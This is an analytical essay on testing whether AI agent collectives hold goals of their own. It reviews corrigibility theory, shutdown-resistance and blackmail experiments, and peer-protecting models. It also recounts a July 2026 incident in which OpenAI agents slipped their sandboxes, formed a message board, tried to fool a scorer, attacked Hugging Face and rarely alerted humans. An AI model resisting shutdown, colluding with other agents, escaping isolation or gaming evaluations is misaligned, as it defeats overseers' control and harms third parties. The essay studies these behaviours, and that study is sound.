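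Organisational theorists reply that a cycle isn't enough. Mossio and Bich require a system to constrain itself, and Moreno and Mossio hold that closure requires several different constraints that depend on one another, as the heart and blood vessels do. A flame has no such set of constraints. Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, goes further and faults the theory's narrow focus on self-production. He would base purpose on regulation, meaning a living system's ability to control its internal processes and behaviour so as to maintain itself. For example, a bacterium that runs out of one sugar switches to digesting another. A flame can't make this kind of adjustment when its wax runs out.

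This reply handles the flame well, and it makes the theory more useful for AI collectives, since a team can regulate itself without manufacturing anything. If the purchasing team switches its workers to a cheaper model in response to a falling budget, it is regulating itself in something like Bich's sense. But regulation is also much of what functionalists mean by pursuing a goal, so the revised theory is less distinct from functionalism. García-Valdecasas argues that the appeal to closure also does not specify the norms by which an organism's activity succeeds or fails.

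Systems that seem to pursue goals without maintaining themselves are more damaging counterexamples. A guided missile adjusts its course to hit a target and destroys itself when it succeeds. A chess program searches for checkmate and does nothing to keep its computer running. The organisational theorist can answer that these goals belong to the people who built the machines, and that checkmate matters to the programmer or the player but not to the program.

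Bich and Arnellos argue in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology* that autopoiesis involves intrinsic instability. A cell has to keep working or it falls apart. By contrast, the company can save the purchasing team to disk and restart it a year later, apparently without harm. The contrast isn't perfect, since clinics freeze human embryos for years without harming them.

Functionalists can reject premise 2. On their account, having a goal requires representational and motivational states that lead to action, but not self-repair. List's analogy with parents suggests that a goal an engineer gave the missile need not remain the engineer's. People also pursue goals that shorten their lives, as when a hunger striker refuses food for a cause.

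The organisational theorist can reply that the theory specifies which systems can have goals and doesn't require every goal to serve survival. A hunger striker is still a living organism, so she can have goals. But closure then doesn't help explain why she wants political reform rather than food. Her beliefs and motives explain that, and the functionalist started with those. Her cause would also remain just as much hers if a hospital took over more and more of the work of keeping her alive.

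The functionalist seems right about what it takes to pursue a goal, and the organisational theorist may still be right about when success matters to the one pursuing it. "A goal of its own" can mean a goal that a system pursues or one whose success matters to the system. For example, a chess program can pursue checkmate in the functional sense even though losing does it no harm.

### A stake in survival

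The withdrawal test therefore bears on whether there is an individual with a stake in its own survival, but it reveals little about which goal that individual has. If one purchasing team favours A and another favours E, and the members of both rebuild a lost scheduler in the same way, the two teams get identical results. The company still needs swap tests to find out what maintains each preference. A team with a negative result can also have a preference, since a team that the platform restarts every hour can buy from A as steadily as one that restarts itself.

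A positive result needs one more check, because a team may repair itself only as a means to another goal. The purchasing team can't buy at the lowest price while its planner is down, so if it pursues that goal competently, it has a reason to replace the planner. The company can remove that reason by telling the team that all orders are complete and no more will come, then stopping the planner. If the workers leave it stopped, they had been maintaining the team for the sake of the orders. If they replace it without being instructed to, the team may have come to pursue survival for its own sake, though a repair routine that runs automatically would look the same.

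## Whether the collective resists reconfiguration

A purchasing team that rebuilds a lost scheduler is responding to what looks like a fault. The company can also change the team openly and see whether the change lasts. Suppose it tells the router to stop passing on orders to supplier A, and a week later A is again getting nine orders in ten. This alone doesn't show that the team resisted, because a change can fail for reasons unrelated to a goal. Resistance to reconfiguration means counteracting an attempt to change or stop a system *because* the change threatens the system's goal.

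### Four reasons why a change fails

The simplest explanation is inertia. When the company bars A, hundreds of orders may already have passed the router's check and be waiting in the queue, and the shared notes still recommend A. If inertia is the whole explanation, the log will show no new kinds of action after the change. A's share will fall as the old orders run out, or at once if the company clears both the queue and the notes.

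The operator may also have built the team to undo changes. Some companies run a program that regularly compares the live settings with an approved copy and restores the approved settings if the two differ. If an engineer edits only the live router, the program reverses her edit at its next check, but the edit stays if she also changes the approved copy. This kind of fault tolerance reverses any unapproved edit, even a corrected spelling, and works even with every model switched off.

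If a single member resists, the log will show new behavior after the change. For example, one worker might tell the engineer that the bar is a mistake, or restore the old setting. To check whether the worker acts on its own, the company can replace the other workers with simple programs that send it routine messages. The resistance came from that worker if it still opposes the bar in this test, and if the full team stops opposing the bar once a different model takes that worker's place.

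If members organise resistance together, they depend on communicating with one another. One worker might notice the bar, another work out which orders it affects, and the planner write to the engineer, although none of them would have acted alone. Opposition should then drop when the company blocks messages and notes between members. For this test, the company has to tell every member about the bar directly, since otherwise they may do nothing only because they haven't heard of it.

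The company should switch off the restoring program first, because it can hide resistance by the members, just as the platform's restart program hid the planner's ability to make repairs.

### Two changes to the router

The most informative comparison is between changes that are equally disruptive but differ in whether they threaten the supposed goal. If resistance is much more common when a change threatens the goal, disruption alone can't explain the resistance.

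Barring A and barring C would be a poor comparison. Each takes one line of code, but the first affects 90% of the orders and the second hardly any. A better pair affects the same orders:

- The router returns every order for A with a message that the company no longer buys from A. The worker has to place the order with another supplier.
- The router returns every order for A with a message that A has new part numbers, and attaches the list. The worker has to correct the order and can then send it to A.

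Both changes send back nine orders in ten and make a worker redo each one. Every supplier has the same prices and delivery times, so neither change threatens the goal of buying cheaply, and only the first threatens a preference for supplier A. The company can check that the two changes are equally troublesome by trying them on a team that has no preference among suppliers but has been told to start with A.

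The company then counts the runs in which a member does something new that would reverse the change or get round it. It should record requests to lift the bar separately from attempts to evade it. Both are evidence of a goal, but a team that objects and then complies is still under the company's control. The causes predict different results:

| Cause | Bar on A | New part numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Inertia | Old orders continue for a while, with no new actions | Same |
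| Restoring program | Change disappears within the hour | Same |
| Resistance, by one member or several | Frequent opposition | Little or no opposition |

Suppose the team opposes the bar on A in 30 of 40 runs and the new part numbers in 4 of 40. The difference is 65 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The company can then vary the threat by barring A for a tenth of orders and then for half, changing the part numbers for the same share each time. If the team is defending its access to A, the gap between how often it opposes the two changes should widen as the share grows.

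The comparison shows what triggers the opposition, but the company still has to isolate members and block their messages to find out how many of them are taking part in it.

### Why most goals favour staying in place

The idea that resistance reveals a goal rests on an argument about what pursuing a goal requires. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) illustrates two of these with a robot built to play chess. By its own standards, the robot should prevent anyone from switching it off, because it could then play no more games. It should also protect its goal, because it would play less chess if the goal changed. Omohundro allows a few exceptions. For instance, a system might gain by adopting a desire for revenge, despite its disadvantages,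 if others can see the desire and leave the system alone because of it.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) built on this argument to describe the opposite kind of agent. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to change it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, which includes creating only corrigible agents. That requirement matters for a collective whose planner starts its own workers.

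Soares and colleagues show how hard this is to design with a model of a shutdown button. An agent receives a value *v* for its ordinary work if nobody presses the button, and a reward *c* for shutting down if somebody does. It can interfere to make a press less likely, which lowers the value of its work by χ. Let *p* be the chance of no press if the agent leaves the button alone, and δ the amount by which interference raises that chance. Interference pays when

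*c* < *v* − χ − *p*χ/δ

Suppose *v* is 100, χ is 10 and the chance of a press is normally 50%. The agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, at the same cost. With these numbers, preventing a press beats leaving the button alone whenever *c* is below 77.5. The expected values are:

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
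|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | **83** | 27 |
| 100 | **100** | 91 | 99 |
| 200 | 150 | 101 | **189** |

If the reward for being shut down is low, the agent protects itself, and if it is high, the agent tries to get itself shut down. It leaves the shutdown button alone when shutting down and continuing to run are worth about the same. Soares and colleagues offer this balance only as a partial solution and say they know of none that meets all their requirements.

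The company wants to infer a goal from resistance to change. Even if the argument is right that having a goal leads to resistance, this inference works only if systems without the goal rarely behave the same way.

### Goals without resistance

An agent can have a goal without resisting reconfiguration. In all three rows of the table, the agent values its ordinary work equally, but it prevents a press only in the first.

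There are other ways to have a goal and accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), the agent's estimate of what is worth doing may be wrong, and the agent takes this into account, so a person reaching for the switch gives it a reason to stop. Soares and colleagues doubt that uncertainty is enough, because an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure which drug works best and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) describes a safety layer designed to stop utility-maximising agents from resisting authorised changes to their goals. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes agents whose goal is to be shut down.

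Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, criticises the inference from goals to resistance. Staying switched on may serve one of an agent's goals without serving all of them together, because the agent may also care about what people want. His example is a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than not, but would rather drop it when his owner tells him to. The purchasing team may likewise prefer A and also prefer to do what the company says. If the team accepts the bar at once, the company has learned only that the team's preference for A is weaker than its obedience. The team might still pay 4% extra for A whenever the company allows it.

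A group also has less reason than a single agent to protect each of its parts. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) notes that when many copies of a system are running, the loss of any one is less catastrophic. A team that wants low prices might therefore let the company shut down one of three workers and oppose only changes that affect its prices.

### Resistance without a goal

A locked configuration file will keep A on the supplier list as reliably as a team determined to keep it there. If the lock covers all the router's settings, the matched comparison can detect it, because the change to the part numbers fails too. But the lock may cover only the supplier list, perhaps because of a contract with A. Then the attempt to bar A fails and the new part numbers go through, which is also what would happen if the team were defending A.

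Crossing the order forms for A and B, as in the earlier experiment, can show whether the resistance comes from the lock or from the team. Once the team has learned that the form for "B" now brings A's parts, and vice versa, the company bars each name in turn. The lock still protects the name "A", but a team that wants A's parts should now oppose the bar on "B".

Opposition can also come from a member that is trying to help the company. *The Oversight Game* (2025) reports a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown. Suppose the workers know, but the company doesn't, that the other four suppliers are out of stock. The workers may oppose the bar on A because it would leave the factory without parts. So before the test, the company has to make sure that the alternatives are as good as A and that the workers know it.

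### Models told to shut down

Most of the experimental evidence comes from single models. Palisade Research, which studies risky behaviour in AI systems, reported in 2025 that some models avoided shutdown in the middle of a task. Thorstad describes the later paper, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that its next request for a problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

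Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance to shutdown. When the user's prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, the resistance rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%. Thorstad points out that this is a single task in which no model could do much harm, and that after the clearer instructions most of the resistance came from one model.

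Rajamanoharan and Nanda, in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, looked for the reason in a similar environment. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition and counted only immediate compliance:

| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown would interrupt the task | 7% |
| Same, but the user had said beforehand to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Same, but the user had said that shutdown came before all other instructions | 100% |
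| Same, and the model would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown came only after the task was finished | 100% |

With the clearest instructions, and in the last condition, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs each.

The 7% figure makes the model look more resistant than it was, because any action other than immediately requesting the next problem counted as a failure, including handing in answers early. Some models also made no request, apparently thinking that this was how to accept shutdown, so the clearest instructions told them to keep requesting problems. The rise from 84% to 100% therefore reflects two changes to the wording.

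The last row is the most useful for locating a goal because it comes close to a threat-matched comparison. The model faces shutdown in both cases, but shutdown threatens the maths task only in the first. The models resisted shutdown more when it threatened the task, which is good evidence that they were pursuing the task but poor evidence that they wanted to survive. The goal came from the user's prompt, which asked for the problems to be finished and didn't make clear whether finishing them or allowing shutdown took priority.

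Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't rule out that the model has a mild preference for staying on. They also found signs that it doubted the threat. Among the runs where it didn't comply at once, the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle came up in its reasoning 33% of the time, and 89% when the user had mentioned shutdown beforehand. Even in Rajamanoharan and Nanda's environment, Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than theirs, so the results depend a good deal on wording.

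One commenter replied under the post that wanting to stay on to finish a task is what Omohundro's kind of argument predicts, and that explicit instructions merely outweighed it. This seems right, and compatible with the results. The remaining disagreement is whether it matters that the goal came from the prompt. It matters a lot to the company, which can rewrite a prompt in a minute. But nobody told the purchasing team to prefer A, and these experiments don't show how strongly a model would defend a goal it got from training.

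### What later studies changed

Two 2026 results also suggest that resistance can come from the prompt. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Google DeepMind researchers re-examined earlier findings of blackmail and sabotage by models facing shutdown. When they removed language stressing how important the goal was, such behaviour dropped to almost nothing. *SchemeArena* (2026) added a long-term goal to the prompt, which raised the rate of scheming to between 74% and 81% in four older models. One of its prompts told the agent to make itself hard to do without so that its deployment would continue, and an agent that resists removal after reading that prompt is following its instructions.

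An Anthropic study that another commenter quotes against Rajamanoharan and Nanda fits this pattern less well. Most of the models it tested still resorted to blackmail when they had no explicit goal and the only threat was replacement by a model with the same aims. In their reasoning, some called self-preservation critical, while others doubted what they had been told about the replacement. Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes, including faulty reasoning about the company's interests, so the result is consistent with a desire to survive but doesn't establish one.

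### Models that protect other models

A model may also oppose a change that threatens another model. Kahn describes experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which a "critic" model had to evaluate another model or manage the files that stored it. Doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. The researchers neither prompted the critic to prevent this nor stressed the importance of its task, but all seven models tested sometimes acted to protect the other model. Gemini 3 Flash did so in 99.7% of runs in one scenario, when its records showed that the two models had worked well together. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to object openly and refuse the task.

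*Peer preservation in LLMs* repeated the original study's main experiments on five models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship. The records gave the other model a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10. In most scenarios, the critic protected trusted peers more often, as in the original study. The exact rates are less certain, because the rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the published ones by more than 20 percentage points, and the original researchers also got different results when they reran that model.

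The replication then replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad score. Across four models, the critics protected people and AI systems at rates that did not differ significantly. A small difference could easily go unnoticed in samples of this size, but the result is evidence against a special loyalty among AI systems. It fits better with the original researchers' suggestion, quoted in Fortune (2026), of "a general aversion to causing perceived harm to other agents".

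This test could be misleading for the purchasing team. If the planner opposes the bar on A because it has read that A will have to dismiss its staff, it will object when A is threatened, even though its goal is to avoid harm. The company could check for this by telling the team that A has plenty of other customers and then barring A.

### Whether any group has resisted

None of these results shows resistance by a group. In the peer experiments, a single critic made all the decisions, and the model it protected did nothing. But Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Pro acted against its own shutdown in 31% of runs when it knew of a peer, compared with 1% when it didn't. Testing each member of a team alone could therefore miss most of the team's resistance, even if that resistance comes from individual members.

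*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends the off-switch problem to several agents and finds particular cases in which uncertainty makes them accept correction, but the work is theoretical and includes no experiments with language models. A search found no controlled study of resistance organised by a group. The closest real case may be the message board that OpenAI's agents built without permission in July 2026, though there is no matched case to compare it with.

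The experiment by Rajamanoharan and Nanda would be easy to adapt. The company gives a four-member purchasing team a batch of orders and announces a shutdown, either halfway through or after the last order. In half the runs, it lets the members communicate. In the other half, it blocks their messages and notes but tells each member about the shutdown.

Suppose each member, tested alone, opposes the early shutdown in 10% of runs. If the four act independently, at least one of them will do so in

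1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

of runs. If they tend to object in the same runs, perhaps because they share a model, the figure will be lower. Now suppose the team opposes the early shutdown in 80% of runs when its members can communicate, in about 34% when they can't, and almost never when the orders are finished. The extra opposition then depends on communication and follows the threat to the orders. The planner might still be directing all of it, so the company should repeat the runs with a planner that only passes messages on.

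Communication can also spread a misunderstanding. A worker that sees its orders stop might report that the router is broken. The planner, which knows about the shutdown but not that it stopped the orders, might then ask another worker to repair the router. The team would undo the company's change even though every member was willing to accept it. To rule this out, the company should tell every member that the shutdown is deliberate, which orders it will stop, and that it takes priority over finishing them.

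## The tests applied to the OpenAI agents' message board of July 2026

The message board that OpenAI's agents built in July 2026 is a harder case than the purchasing team because nobody orchestrated it. OpenAI gave the agents separate tasks in sandboxes that should have cut them off from each other and the internet, but they found each other through a service they all used to install software. About 1,200 agents formed a group with coordinators, rules and joint projects, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody tested where the group's goals were located, but four events that month give some evidence because they changed parts of the system much as an experimenter might have.

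### What the agents built

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed the incident from the board and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a target program through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. This was impossible for an estimated 30 to 40% of the targets, which the test's developers had not intended. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents in the shared service.

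On the evening of July 8, an agent calling itself PHASEONE10841 posted a request for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by the end of July 13 the total exceeded 70,000 messages and files. The agents worked out within hours how to produce the flags and could have passed by submitting them. But they had read the paper describing the test and believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. Because they believed this, hundreds of agents spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face hoped to learn how it worked.

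The agents were the members of this collective, and the board was their shared notes. OpenAI was the operator, but it had not connected the agents or assigned them any joint work. The only orchestration came from the agents themselves. Some became coordinators, and others became recruiters who sought volunteers for risky experiments. The agents marked messages with words such as HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP to avoid interfering with one another.

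These conventions sometimes worked well. In one case, a shared file disappeared while the agent that owned it was silent. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write there. It looked up what an earlier agent had done, announced a countdown, and restored the file when no veto came. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent proposed something with higher stakes, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when nobody answered.

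Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices and far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading, and may have exaggerated how well the group coordinated. The investigators could not query the main model, OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the agreed questions excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators traced nearly all of a random sample of 100 messages to agents in their transcripts, so the basic counts are fairly reliable, more so than the claims about motives and influence.

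### The erased board

An accident can count as an intervention if it changes one part of a system and leaves the other causes unchanged, but none of the four events fully meets this condition.

The first event predates PHASEONE10841's board. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had been leaving one another notes in the same service since May. After an outage on July 4, the company took the service offline, and on July 6 it switched to a fresh copy, which erased the messages. The tests resumed on July 7. By 17:00 UTC the next day, new agents had a new board, and at about 23:00 PHASEONE10841 started the main board without knowing about the other.

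The new agents can't have got instructions to build a board from the old messages, just as the purchasing team's preference couldn't have come back through its cleared notes. Two boards appeared separately within hours, so something about the agents or their situation must have made building one likely.

However, the agents running the main model had been trained while the earlier board existed, and anything the model learned from it would have remained after the board was erased. OpenAI had also restricted what agents could do with the service, while the kind of task stayed the same. The event therefore doesn't show whether the agents were repeating a habit learned from the old board or had found a solution that any capable agent with an impossible task would find. To tell which, OpenAI would have to compare two versions of the model, one trained with access to a board and one without, on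 the same tasks in a freshly installed service.

It is also doubtful that a *goal* survived the erasure. The wish to contact other agents returned, but contact is a means to a goal. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* (2026) notes that OpenAI found unauthorised communication "usually" began as external memory, with an agent storing something for its own use. Similarly, PHASEONE10841 spent about seven hours testing whether the service could help with its own task before it thought of asking for help there.

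### A successor with the same task

About ten hours after the main board began, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. It asked for notes, and PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. The new agent then became the main coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to other agents.

This resembles replacing the planner in the purchasing team. The projects continued under a new coordinator, so they didn't depend on PHASEONE10841 staying in charge. But the successor had an identical task and received the old coordinator's notes, and either could have been enough to make it pursue the same aims. PHASEONE10841 was also still active later that day, repeating other agents' experiments, and its request for access to Hugging Face data started the search that led to the attack. Many agents were already working on the projects when the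 successor took over.

A proper swap would remove the old coordinator and vary the new one's task and notes separately. If a new coordinator with a solvable task and no notes took up the same projects, the group would be a more plausible source of the projects' direction. If only new coordinators with the old coordinator's impossible task took them up, the task would be the more plausible source.

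A later change of coordinators provides more evidence about whether the group had a ruler. The new coordinator showed little interest in Hugging Face at first. On July 11, an agent posted a way into the company's systems, and hundreds of agents abandoned other projects to use it. Other agents coordinated most of the attack, while the new coordinator sent only a few assignments related to it. The group's main activity changed without an order from its most prominent coordinator, which would not have happened if the group had merely been carrying out that coordinator's goal.

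### Two models on one board

Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model and 5% ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The behaviour therefore appeared in both models, and removing only the internal model might not have stopped it.

Still, this is a weak substitute for a model swap. Agents running the internal model created the board, and Sol agents joined a group that already had projects and conventions. No group consisted only of Sol agents, so the incident doesn't show whether they would have started one. The models also come from the same developer, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls them comparable in scale. They may share whatever training produced the behaviour.

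Sol agents may have been less likely to join the attack than agents running the internal model. Of the 1,196 transcripts that mention the board's address, 122 (about 10%) come from Sol agents. If Sol agents made up 5% of the 700 attackers, then about 35 of the 122 (29%) joined the attack, compared with about 665 of the 1,074 agents running the internal model (62%). However, the 5% is a rounded estimate, and Sol agents may have arrived at different times or had smaller budgets. Someone with the transcripts could check by comparing agents of both models that reached the board in the same hour.

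### The night of July 12

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment. By early that morning, all eleven agents that the analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack had stopped. Activity on the board then fell sharply. The investigators don't know the cause, but they suspect an outside process because so many agents stopped at once and the investigators had not seen agents discuss a time when many budgets would run out.

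The group lost ordinary members as well as its coordinators, so its collapse alone doesn't show that it depended on the coordinators. A smaller group posts fewer messages even if nobody was leading it. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 300 of 400 agents stop and the number of messages falls by 75%. The remaining agents are then as active as before, and losing the coordinators has had no visible effect. A fall of 95% would be evidence that the coordinators, or perhaps the size of the group, had kept the others working. The investigators could make this comparison with their data, but they don't report it.

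The attack had also produced little that helped agents fool the scorer, so they had a reason to lose interest anyway. On July 13 Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, which makes the later decline even harder to interpret.

But the group continued. On July 13 another coordinator emerged, and agents began signing messages cryptographically after one had accidentally impersonated another. A later wave of agents found the board and started signing too. This is evidence that conventions could outlast the agents who started them, though the later agents had similar models and tasks to the earlier ones and might have needed little more than the old messages to adopt the practice.

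### One cause for many agents

Many copies of one model, given similar tasks, can behave alike without the group having a goal of its own. On this common-cause explanation, each agent was trying to get a passing score, many couldn't get one honestly, and each recognized that sharing information would help. Training may have strengthened the tendency to share. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigators did not pursue this.

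Agents appear to have invented the personal mailbox, a place where others could leave messages for one agent, twice within about five hours. Nobody used the first one. Agents also immediately understood terse messages from unfamiliar agents, perhaps because they were all nearly identical. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* reports similar boards on a public wiki and in a code repository at the UK's AI Security Institute, so the tendency to create them isn't limited to this service.

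Later experiments support the same conclusion but don't settle the matter. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) found that a single configuration line listing a shared board was enough for agents to start coordinating on it. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) added a sentence to the prompt telling agents they had been trained to collaborate, and the agents contacted others much more often. The paper calls this "crude evidence" that such training could encourage unwanted coordination, since the added sentence works like an instruction, which agents may follow without having had the training.

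But a common cause can't explain everything, because some conventions clearly spread by contact. About eight hours after the second mailbox appeared, an agent inspected a mailbox of the same kind and copied the pattern. The model made mailboxes easy to invent, but one version became common through the board. *The Mechanics of a Swarm* argues similarly about its wiki agents that a marker based on a task written in May 2026 can't have come from training data, but the disposition to form such markers may have.

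### Agents that risked their own tasks

A stronger objection to the common-cause explanation is that some agents risked failing their own task to gain information for others. Other agents persuaded some of them to run experiments that could disable their own target, and some lost their runs. An agent that wanted only its own passing score would have had no reason to take that risk.

Many volunteers had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that had nearly spent their budgets, or that had already seen the flag and believed the scorer would reject them for it. One agent with a very large budget hesitated to give it up, then reasoned that its prospects were probably near zero anyway. Another, KAM1196A, promised to take part, tried to delay, and gave in after a second agent urged it to keep its promise. The investigators could not establish whether it went through with the experiment.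 The agent that first proposed one type of experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too great.

The sacrifices are evidence against the explanation that every agent cares only about its own score, but not against the explanation that training gave every agent some concern for its peers. In that case, "help the others" would be a goal of each member, and the rest would still have it if any one member were removed.

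The agents' stated reasons favour individual aims. The analysis agents labelled the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, on the morning of July 11. An agent could have more than one reason:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
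| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the collective | 21 |

The main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60 of them and finding solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels carefully. The most common motive is also ambiguous, since knowledge of the scorer would help both the agent that found it and everyone who read about it on the board. The reasoning an agent writes down also may not be what caused its action.

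The main coordinator's limited role is better evidence against a ruler than against a common cause. During its active periods, the successor to PHASEONE10841 sent about 10% of all assignments, and its share fell from about 20% on July 9 to about 5% by July 11. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to it, so the share for the whole group could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%. Counting assignments also understates the coordinator's influence if it chose the directions in which others then delegated. The ruler test for the purchasing team would settle this better, by changing the coordinator's goal and checking whether the group's projects change to match.

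### Authority without a corporate mind

Grinbaum (2026), in *The Hermon Moment*, distinguishes the message board, a place to store text, from "the Board", an entity that the agents created by using the message board. He calls the Board an entity because nobody set it up as an agent, it persisted while members came and went, it was a single whole with different roles inside it, and its prescriptions changed what members did.

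The fourth test is the core of Grinbaum's argument. The agents produced conventions and commitments through small exchanges, and later agents met these as rules already in force. Grinbaum calls this self-transcendence and compares it to queues and markets, which constrain the people who make them up. KAM1196A wrote "We should obey collective" when considering its promise. Another agent wanted to email the owner of a dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent. A third agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the agent that had asked dropped the plan. Only three to six agents considered alerting a human to what was happening, and none did. Some reported their concerns to the board instead.

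Grinbaum does not go as far as attributing corporate agency to the Board. It had no fixed membership, no single procedure for reaching decisions and no way for anyone to hold it responsible. He describes leadership as a function that came from the network rather than from any one coordinator. His conclusion fits the criteria that List and Pettit apply to firms, since nothing turned the agents' contributions into decisions of the whole. A few agents settled one proposal by veto, but there was no vote on whether to attack Hugging Face.

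On a deflationary reading, even this overstates what happened. On this view, 1,200 agents had a place to leave messages, each agent read the messages and decided what to do, and phrases such as "obey collective" came from human writing about teams. Grinbaum himself points out that news reports quickly described the agents as a "swarm" or "hive mind" that wanted and decided things. His title refers to an ancient story in which fallen angels bind themselves by an oath on Mount Hermon. He uses the story to illustrate the human habit of retelling a gradual process as a founding act, and warns that blaming a collective may draw scrutiny away from the people who designed and supervised the system. But he maintains that the agents treated the Board's prescriptions as reasons before any journalist wrote about them.

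The two readings disagree less than they seem to, because someone could accept that a HOLD influenced agents and still deny that an additional entity issued it. An experimenter could give one agent a copy of the board, with no other agents running, and test whether it obeys a HOLD as often as agents did in July. If it does, the text alone is enough to influence an agent, without a group running at the time. Grinbaum could accept this result, since agents still had to produce the text.

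Grinbaum's claim about influence seems well supported for particular conventions, though agents also broke HOLDs and overwrote one another's work. The claim that there was a single Board is weaker, because agents used several channels, formed separate teams around identical tasks and sometimes fought over shared resources. Authority over members also does not amount to a goal, since a queue can constrain people without having one. Grinbaum's reading makes it plausible that the group's conventions helped control what agents did, but it leaves open whether the aim of fooling the scorer belonged to the group or to each of its members.

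### Tests nobody has run

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that seeing agents converge on a board doesn't show why they converged. Finding out requires controlled comparisons, and the simplest would vary whether the agents share notes. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) uses one condition in which agents can't store notes and another in which each has a private store. The private store removes only the sharing, since agents can still keep notes. If isolated agents with private stores pursued the same ways of cheating as often as agents with a common board, the models and tasks would explain why the agents chose those aims, and the board would explain at most how far they got.

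An experimenter could test whether an agent was working for itself or for the others by telling it privately and truthfully that it had already passed, then letting it continue. An agent that cared only about its own score should stop. One that kept looking for a general way to fool the scorer, or still accepted risky assignments, would be pursuing something beyond its own score. Repeating the test with and without messages from other agents would show whether concern for them depends on contact.

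Testing whether the group can be modelled as one agent would require predictions made in advance. The agents already had the flags, and only a false belief stopped them from submitting. An experimenter could convincingly tell one member that nobody will read the transcripts. If the group works as one agent seeking passing scores, the news should spread, the projects aimed at the scorer should end and most members should submit. If members ignore the news or don't pass it on, the single-agent model fails. Scoring the group's goal-directedness would require listing its options at each step, which is hard because the agents kept inventing new ones.

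The incident did not test resistance to reconfiguration either. Nobody told the group that its board would close, and when agents lost access to Hugging Face, some assumed a fault or an expired password and waited. A threat-matched test would compare how agents respond to an announcement that the board will close with how they respond to an equally disruptive move to a new address. To test self-maintenance, an experimenter would remove the board without explanation and see whether members rebuilt it for the group or only sought help with their own tasks.

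These experiments would need a sealed copy of the service with no route to the internet, harmless targets and a mixture of possible and impossible tasks. They wouldn't need 1,200 agents, because the original board had a working group of about 50 within three hours. Twenty separate groups of 50 would be more informative than one huge group, because each group counts as a single observation. The main obstacle is that OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the original model and closed it to its own researchers. Outsiders would have to use GPT-5.6 Sol or another model, and a failure to reproduce the behaviour might only show that the model was different.

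During the incident, waves of resets wiped some agents' recent memory but left their messages on the board, and one agent later found messages that it didn't remember sending. These resets were close to Cahyono's replacement of an agent with a copy that lacks its memory. An analyst could use the existing records to check how often the reset agents resumed the same assignment, and whether they did so only after reading the board. Some resets may have resulted from the agents' own experiments, so the analyst would have to compare agents that were doing similar work before the resets.
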